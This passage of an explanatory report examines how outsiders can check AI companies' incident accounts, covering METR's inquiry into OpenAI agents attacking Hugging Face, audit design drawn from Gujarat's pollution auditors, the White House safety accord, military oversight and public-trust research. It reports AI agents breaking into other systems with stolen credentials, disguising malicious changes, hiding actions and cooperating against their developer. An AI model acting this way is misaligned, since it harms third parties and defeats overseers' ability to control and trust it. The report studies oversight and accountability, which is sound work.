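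The inspector general's method for finding missing reports would be harder to use for AI incidents. About a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm, so a sample of 780 was large enough to find hundreds of events. Anthropic found four break-ins among about 481 million transcripts. If each appeared in one transcript, a random sample of a million would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Inspectors would have to search for warning signs, as Anthropic did, or study lesser misconduct that happens more often.

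Armed forces have far fewer strikes to review than developers have transcripts, so an inspector from outside the responsible command could examine every strike with credible reports of civilian deaths and compare the target file with officials' statements. But the file would show AI's part in a strike only if staff had recorded using it.

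## Can outside investigators and auditors check what companies say?

Outsiders can check much of what an AI company says about an incident if the company gives them its records and lets them publish. In the summer of 2026, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and ended up disagreeing with the company about why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had set the dates they could examine, and it could remove confidential material from their report. The public may learn even less from the audits that six companies have since promised the White House, because each company will hire its own auditor and does not appear to have promised to publish the results.

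### Six days at OpenAI

METR conducted a third-party investigation, an inquiry into one incident by people outside the organisation responsible. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July, eight days after announcing the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

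The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misconduct. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was reasonable but also convenient for the company, because replacing a bad test is easier than replacing a bad model. METR found that the test had contributed to the misconduct, because so many of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended.

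OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would help. None of the seven questions was about what OpenAI's staff knew or decided.

A month after METR published, the New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. It also reported that executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Duball recounts this reporting in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. METR could have answered all seven of its questions correctly without discovering any of this.

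The agreement let METR describe its scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used its internal research model. METR said in the public version that, apart from the cuts it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

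METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. METR couldn't have analysed the transcripts in the time it had without this help.

In late July, METR set out the access a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR got some of this access at OpenAI.

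| Access METR recommends | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the attacking agents, but not the research model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searching the training data | None described; the causes in training were out of scope |

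For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way would mostly miss agents that had stayed out of the attack or done something else wrong. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, using a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR tested whether this set was complete by picking 100 board messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Future auditors could use the same test to check a company's selection of evidence against a second record, although in this case the second record also came from OpenAI.

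The AI agents that did most of METR's reading produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an AI reviewer's summary didn't make clear that a change submitted to a private Hugging Face project was malicious. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit the change and had given it a harmless-looking description. METR expected there were other errors it hadn't caught.

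Critics thought the arrangement was far too weak. They argued that three people were too few, and that it made no sense to stop at 13 July when the agents had gone on to seize more of OpenAI's own systems. They also objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer, because a model that had cooperated with other agents against its developer's wishes might also cover up for them. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut material from it and decide not to invite METR again.

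METR acknowledged most of these limitations but still thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". It pointed out that OpenAI had brought in outsiders during its own inquiry and had supplied more data when they asked. The result supports METR's view to some extent, since an investigator under OpenAI's control would probably not have contradicted the company's explanation of the motive. But the precedent could do harm if the next developer cites it to justify the same right to redact and the same limits on dates, which an airline can't impose on American crash investigators.

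### What makes an audit informative

An audit is a recurring check of an organisation's claims against evidence and a standard, whether or not anything is known to have gone wrong. METR has also done something close to an audit. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. The Decoder writes that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they tried to hide what they had done.

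A favourable audit means little if the company picked an auditor who wanted to please it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that assesses safety controls it helped to design. The concern is reasonable, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Auditors should disclose their other business with the company and let someone else review their work.

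An auditor's access and the scope of the audit matter as much as the auditor's independence. An honest auditor who sees only the logs a company has selected may never learn what is missing. If the company keeps the worst risks out of the audit, customers may mistake a good report on a few controls for approval of the whole system. The auditor also needs the right to publish unfavourable findings, or at least to say that the company has withheld them.

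Few people have all the skills for this work. Desai points out that specialists who understand how models behave may not know how to examine a company's internal controls, and experienced auditors may not understand the models. Investigators and auditors also need a standard to test against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, warned that third-party audits and several other requirements rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Some are now in development. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

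### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before.

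Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team checked about a fifth of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which include soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were also more truthful under the new one.

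The table uses these figures to estimate how reliable a pass was, based on 100 plants. It assumes that auditors never failed a plant that met the limit. The last column applies the 80% reduction to particulates alone, although that figure is an average over several pollutants.

| | Old system | With 80% fewer false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plants over the limit | 59 | 59 |
| Plants that passed | 93 | About 51 |
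| Plants that passed but were over the limit | 52 | About 10 |
| Chance that a plant with a pass was over the limit | 56% | About 20% |

A plant picked at random had a 59% chance of being over the limit. For a plant that had passed an old-style audit, the chance was still 56%, so the regulator learned almost nothing from the audits.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. The experiment can't show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

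AI companies could copy much of this. They could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. As a back-check, a second team could re-examine some of the transcripts an auditor had passed, or the body could hide known examples of misconduct among the records and count how many the auditor found. If an auditor found only 20 of 50 planted break-ins, their claim that there had been no real ones would not be convincing.

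Other parts of the experiment would be harder to reproduce for AI. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants at a chimney and compared them with a legal limit, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring an AI model's tendency to deceive. The state also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and few outsiders are qualified to examine them, so random assignment might give a company an auditor that used to work for it or now works for a rival. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish plants, while American AI auditors have no such regulator to report to.

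### The audits promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

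The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House published the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
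| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Each company could therefore have an auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The gap may do no harm, since the auditor could use the time to study the company's systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as calling the standards "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Until those exist, a company with low standards could get a better report than a company with demanding ones.

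Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord settles very little compared with the reformed system in Gujarat, or even with METR's visit to OpenAI.

| | Gujarat's new system | METR at OpenAI | Accord audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider? | Random assignment | OpenAI agreed to work with METR | Each company hires its own |
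| Who pays? | A central pool | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Presumably the company |
| What is the standard? | Legal pollution limits | None; METR answered factual questions | Probably the company's own |
| Who sees the results? | The state regulator | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | The board committee; no announced duty to publish |
| Does anyone check the auditor? | Yes, by repeating some readings | Not formally | Nothing announced |

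The accord's auditors are supposed to assess a company's controls, but nothing announced so far requires them to compare its public statements with its records. A company could therefore pass its audit and still publish a misleading account of an incident. The companies could fix this by asking auditors to confirm how many times agents had entered other people's systems, when staff found out and whom they told.

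There is no formal penalty for breaking the accord. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that normally acts against companies for deceiving consumers.

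*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports the FRONTIER Act's plan to license independent organisations to assess developers' safety measures. It argues that if OpenAI or Anthropic had stayed silent in July, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents. The argument is strong in Anthropic's case, but Hugging Face had already detected the OpenAI attack and might have traced it. Licensing alone would not be enough. Gujarat's regulator had approved the auditors who passed so many polluting plants, and the auditors' incentives changed only when the plants no longer chose and paid them.

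The government's reviews of AI models are also hard to check, because the White House has kept its framework for them confidential. In a 9 September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the framework.

### Checks that need no permission

Anyone who can use a public AI model can test it. For example, if a company says its model rarely cheats, outsiders can give the model tasks that are hard to complete honestly and count how often it cheats.

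Such tests can't verify what happened in an incident. Outsiders also couldn't have tested the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never released it. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, and developers can train them on scenarios that testers have published. A tester that sells AI security services stands to gain if customers worry about misbehaving agents, though this matters less if it publishes enough detail for others to repeat its tests.

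The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do and promise. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The experts could check some claims without inside access, for example by comparing old safety pledges with new ones. They found that four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous.

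The index can't reveal an incident that a company has hidden or missed. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. By then its models had broken into other organisations' systems, but neither Anthropic nor the graders knew. The grade may have fairly reflected Anthropic's openness about what it knew, but it didn't show whether the company knew what its agents were doing.

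Courts can go further, because they can order a company to hand over internal documents. Duball mentions a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law against unauthorised computer access over the Hugging Face attack. If the case goes ahead, the lawyers could ask about the management decisions that METR's agreement excluded. But lawsuits take years, judges can keep evidence secret, and a settlement could end the case before anything important comes out.

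Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies that sell shares to the public have good reason to be accurate there. The risk of lawsuits also encourages broad warnings, which are hard to prove wrong and give little information about any particular incident. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that its models' autonomy could lead to "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

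### Who could audit a defence ministry?

An audit of an AI developer would not show how an army had used its model. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used its model, Claude. He also said the use didn't break Anthropic's rules, because a human had made the final decision. But if Anthropic didn't know how Claude was used, it could hardly have confirmed how much that human had relied on it. Confirming that would require access to the military's own records.

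In the United States, an inspector general is the obvious candidate to investigate, because this official works within a department but does not answer to the commanders involved. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the 2021 Kabul drone strike and, about two months after it, publicly blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The Pentagon's inspector general could do the same for Minab and ask Central Command for the target file and Maven's logs.

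Inspectors general are not fully independent, however. The defence secretary can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect operational plans or intelligence, but must then tell Congress why. Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The office has still criticised the current secretary, Pete Hegseth, reporting in December 2025 that he had put forces at risk by sending details of a planned strike over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth had refused an interview and sent a written statement instead. The Pentagon's spokesman called the report a "total exoneration".

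Congressional committees can demand documents and question officials under oath, and they control the Pentagon's budget. But the majority party usually decides whether to issue a subpoena, so a committee may avoid embarrassing a president from that party. Congress also has auditors at the Government Accountability Office, who identified problems with the military's target database in 2020. Their warning shows that an outside body can find a weakness years before it contributes to a disaster, but that this is of limited use if nobody has to fix it.

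Congress or the Pentagon could also appoint outside experts with security clearances to read the secret evidence and publish a summary, as the Defense Science Board did for the Patriot missile system. To investigate Minab, the group would need both someone who understands Maven and people who know how officers choose targets. It would also need the right to tell Congress if the Pentagon withheld records.

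The Netherlands tried a similar approach after one of its aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. An independent commission reported in January 2025 that the defence ministry had given parliament incomplete and incorrect information. A few weeks later, the ministry found video of the strike that it had thought no longer existed.

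## Whom does the public believe about AI risk, and does candour earn trust?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and polls taken since the incidents of summer 2026 show only small changes in opinion. Experiments suggest that an organisation does better to admit a failure than to let others expose it. But it can still lose customers by admitting the failure, and an admission helps less when it comes late or follows several earlier ones.

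### Whom people trust, and for what

Surveys of trust in AI ask about different groups and word their questions differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses in general. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the wording of two questions about companies and the government, and The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the answers. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the political parties (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The polling company Ipsos asks people in many countries which professions they find trustworthy, without mentioning AI risk. Its latest figures for scientists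 are in Ipsos (2026), and figures for armed forces are in Ipsos (2024).

| Trust in | Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults; published 30 September 2026 | How much people trust them | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| Companies | Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Confidence in them "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% little or none |
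| The US government | Pew Research Center | The same adults | Confidence in it "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% little or none |
| Political parties | Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Which party people trust on AI | About 40% neither |
| Businesses | Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in them to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
| Scientists | Ipsos | 31 countries, 2026 | Whether they are trustworthy | 57% yes |
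| Technology entrepreneurs | Ipsos | 31 countries, 2026 | The same | 31% yes; 22% in the US |
| Armed forces | Ipsos | 23,530 adults in 32 countries, May–June 2024 | The same | 43% yes |

The public trusts scientists most on AI risk, though people who trust scientists in general may not trust those who work on AI. In a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans preferred scientific organisations and government regulators to technology companies when asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. However, the institute campaigns for tougher controls on AI.

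There is much less evidence about armed forces and AI. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Between 76% and 82% had confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. Confidence in governments and companies was much lower. The survey took place more than three years before the Minab strike.

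None of the questions in the table is about whether people believe what an organisation says after a failure. Questions about trust in AI products don't measure this either. Ipsos found that 23% of people consider AI chatbots trustworthy. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie and colleagues found that 46% of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries were willing to trust AI systems. Someone who uses Claude every day may still doubt Anthropic's account of a break-in, and someone who dislikes chatbots may believe the account because it is embarrassing for the company.

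The closest match is a question in AP-NORC (2026) about information from federal agencies, which 44% of Americans trusted at least a moderate amount. Between 2024 and 2026, that share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so many people seem to judge the information by who is in charge. A decline in the information's reliability could explain the fall among Democrats, but not the rise among Republicans. People may judge the Pentagon's statements about Minab in the same way.

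High trust does not prove honesty either. Edelman (2026), a public relations firm, averages people's trust in business, government, the media and charities. China and the United Arab Emirates each score 80, the United States 47 and Britain 44. These scores may differ partly because journalists in some countries are freer to publish evidence against officials.

### Did the incidents change opinion?

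The best baseline is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The centre interviewed mostly the same Americans in the spring and again in June and July, finishing two days before OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

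Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that distrust of AI had also grown before the announcement. The share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, so the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July can't explain that rise.

Later polls show a modest change at most. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults in September, and 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance. In the same month, 53% told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives the March poll's margin of error as 3.3 points, so the two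 polls could have missed a small shift.

Gallup found that trust in businesses fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but a year-on-year comparison can't isolate the effect of one summer. Pew surveyed 5,273 Americans in October and found that more people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. The other increases that Park (2026) highlights in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* concern the environment and education, which have little to do with agents breaking into servers.

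The incidents may still have had an effect that these polls can't separate from other news. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and AI companies called for a slowdown. A better test would compare people interviewed just before and just after 21 July. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 5 July to 1 August, so its data could be used to try this, although the sample was not random.

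### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, an idea known as the asymmetry principle. He gave 103 students 45 invented news items about the managers of a nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust, and rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7.

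Bad news generally had much stronger effects on trust than good news. The only good news with a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to close the plant. If people react to AI companies the same way, a promise to be careful will do little for trust, but an outside body with real power might do more. That would fit the 86% support for compulsory independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac University Poll.

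Slovic suggested several reasons for the asymmetry. An accident happens on a particular day and makes the news, but years of safe operation do not. People also give bad events more weight than good ones, and find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Once people distrust an organisation, they tend to avoid contact with it that might change their minds.

The study has clear weaknesses. The students were predicting their own reactions to imaginary events, and the good and bad events were not equally dramatic. A cover-up is a much bigger event than a well-run training programme, so the choice of events may explain some of the difference.

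Later research also found that people's existing views matter. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried a similar exercise with 396 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But people with firm views for or against the food mostly interpreted the news to fit those views, and the asymmetry was clearest among those in the middle. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that the asymmetry was weaker for news about general policies than about specific events.

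This may be one reason the polls moved so little after July. Many Americans already distrusted AI companies, while enthusiasts could take the disclosures as a sign of responsible behaviour.

### What happens when an organisation admits a failure

Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal a damaging fact about their own side before their opponents can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) tested the tactic in mock trials and found that it reduced the damage. In three experiments reported in *Softening the Blow*, Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe (2014) found that people considered a company more trustworthy when it revealed bad news about itself than when somebody else did.

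Those experiments compare admitting a problem with being exposed. A company that expects never to be caught needs to know how candour compares with saying nothing useful, and research on vaccines gives some idea. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. People who read an open account of its drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated. By analogy, an AI developer that describes its model's failures might be trusted more but sell less.

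Candour can have large benefits outside the laboratory. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when its care was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, a drop of about 65%, and new claims of all kinds fell by 36%. The study had no comparison group, though, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. It also measured claims and lawsuits rather than trust, and the compensation probably mattered as well as the honesty.

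Research on when trust recovers suggests three limits for AI companies:

- **People may see the admission as a tactic.** Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams (2003) found that stealing thunder stopped working once the opposing lawyer pointed out to mock jurors what the other side was doing.
- **The failure may be one of several.** Timothy Coombs (2004) found that people can hold an organisation more responsible for an accident when they learn that it has had similar ones before.
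- **The organisation may already have misled people.** Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, had volunteers play a game in which they could entrust money to a partner. Trust recovered after a partner behaved selfishly and then well. If the partner had also deceived them, it never fully recovered, even after an apology.

OpenAI repeatedly had to explain incidents in 2026, and others often made them public first, as with the German wiki and the Medicare breach. But OpenAI was the first to reveal publicly that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The experiments suggest that this admission should have earned it more credit than those it made after others had disclosed the incidents.

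Peter Kim and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial when someone had been incompetent, but a denial worked better when someone was accused of dishonesty. Denials did badly if evidence of guilt came out later. A company therefore has a reason to describe an incident as a technical mistake, which it can safely apologise for, and to deny that it concealed anything.

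### Does the most open company look the most dangerous?

One complaint about voluntary disclosure is that it makes the most honest company look worst. Anthropic published accounts of its models' misconduct in July, September and October, and each led to new headlines about Claude. Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper (2003) saw a similar effect when they tested journalists' reactions to a company that announced its own crisis. The journalists found its spokespeople more credible but were also more interested in the story.

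Raw counts can also rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one developer finds 80% of the break-ins by its agents and publishes all 8 that it finds, while a rival finds only 10% and publishes 2. The first has probably had about 10 break-ins and the second about 20, but a newspaper that compared 8 with 2 would call the first company more dangerous. To compare the two, readers would need to know how hard each company had searched and how many test runs it had carried out.

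There is some evidence against the complaint. In the Future of Life Institute's safety index, experts gave Anthropic the highest grade and failed most of the companies that had not answered its survey, so people who follow the subject closely can reward openness.

The public may not distinguish between the companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about "the leaders of AI companies" as a group, and YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. If people judge the industry as a whole, an admission by one developer also hurts its silent rivals. Candour would then be less of a competitive disadvantage, but an honest company would also gain little from its reputation.

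### Are alarming disclosures publicity?

Some people suspect the opposite, that companies publish frightening stories to make their products look powerful. Companies do have reasons to exaggerate, and OpenAI gave sceptics some grounds for suspicion in July when it described a research prototype in words that suggested a coming product. It also announced a sophisticated attack on a well-known company but did not disclose a less impressive incident, in which agents had filled a dormant wiki with spam.

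But publicity is a poor explanation for the disclosures as a whole. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's admission brought it legal trouble. Anthropic's report of the false murder tip is unlikely to have attracted customers. If the companies hoped to win over the public, they seem to have failed, judging by the polls, although they might care more about impressing investors and business customers.

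A suspicious reader has good reason to look for outside records, such as Hugging Face's, but suspicion alone doesn't show that an account is false.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust* that people should trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, which she calls well-placed trust. She thinks raising trust is the wrong goal because people who trust a liar are worse off for it. To place trust well, they have to judge whether a person or organisation is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.

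They therefore need evidence that they can understand and check. O'Neill doubts that transparency alone provides it. An organisation can publish so much that few people can assess it, and staff who know that everything will become public may write more evasively. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and an organisation can deceive people while publishing a great deal.

The amount of trust matters less than the evidence behind it, as an invented example shows. Suppose organisations make 100 statements about AI incidents, 70 of them true and 30 false.

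| How a reader decides | False statements believed | True statements rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Believes nothing | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Believes 70 statements at random | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Uses evidence that exposes 80% of false statements but wrongly discredits 10% of true ones | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The reader who believes 70 of the statements has exactly the right amount of trust, but makes more mistakes than the one who believes everything. Only the reader with evidence does well. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. If Services Australia believed OpenAI's first assurance about credentials, it might have left stolen ones in use. Disbelieving everything is dangerous too, because a website owner who assumes that every warning from an AI company is a stunt may ignore one about their own server.

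OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack illustrates O'Neill's concern. It revealed a great deal, but most readers couldn't test its main claims because they lacked METR's access and computing power. The report was still useful to the public, because specialists could compare it with METR's findings and Hugging Face's timeline and point out where the accounts differed. Ordinary readers then have to decide which specialists to believe, but this is easier when the specialists work for different organisations and can correct each other in public. Independent audits could help in the same way if the auditors published their results.

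O'Neill also suggests that organisations can earn trust by making themselves vulnerable to the people they deal with, as a shop does when it promises to take back anything a customer doesn't like. If an AI developer's agent broke into an organisation's systems, the developer could do something similar by giving that organisation the exact time and origin of every request the agent made, and letting it publish any differences from its own server logs.
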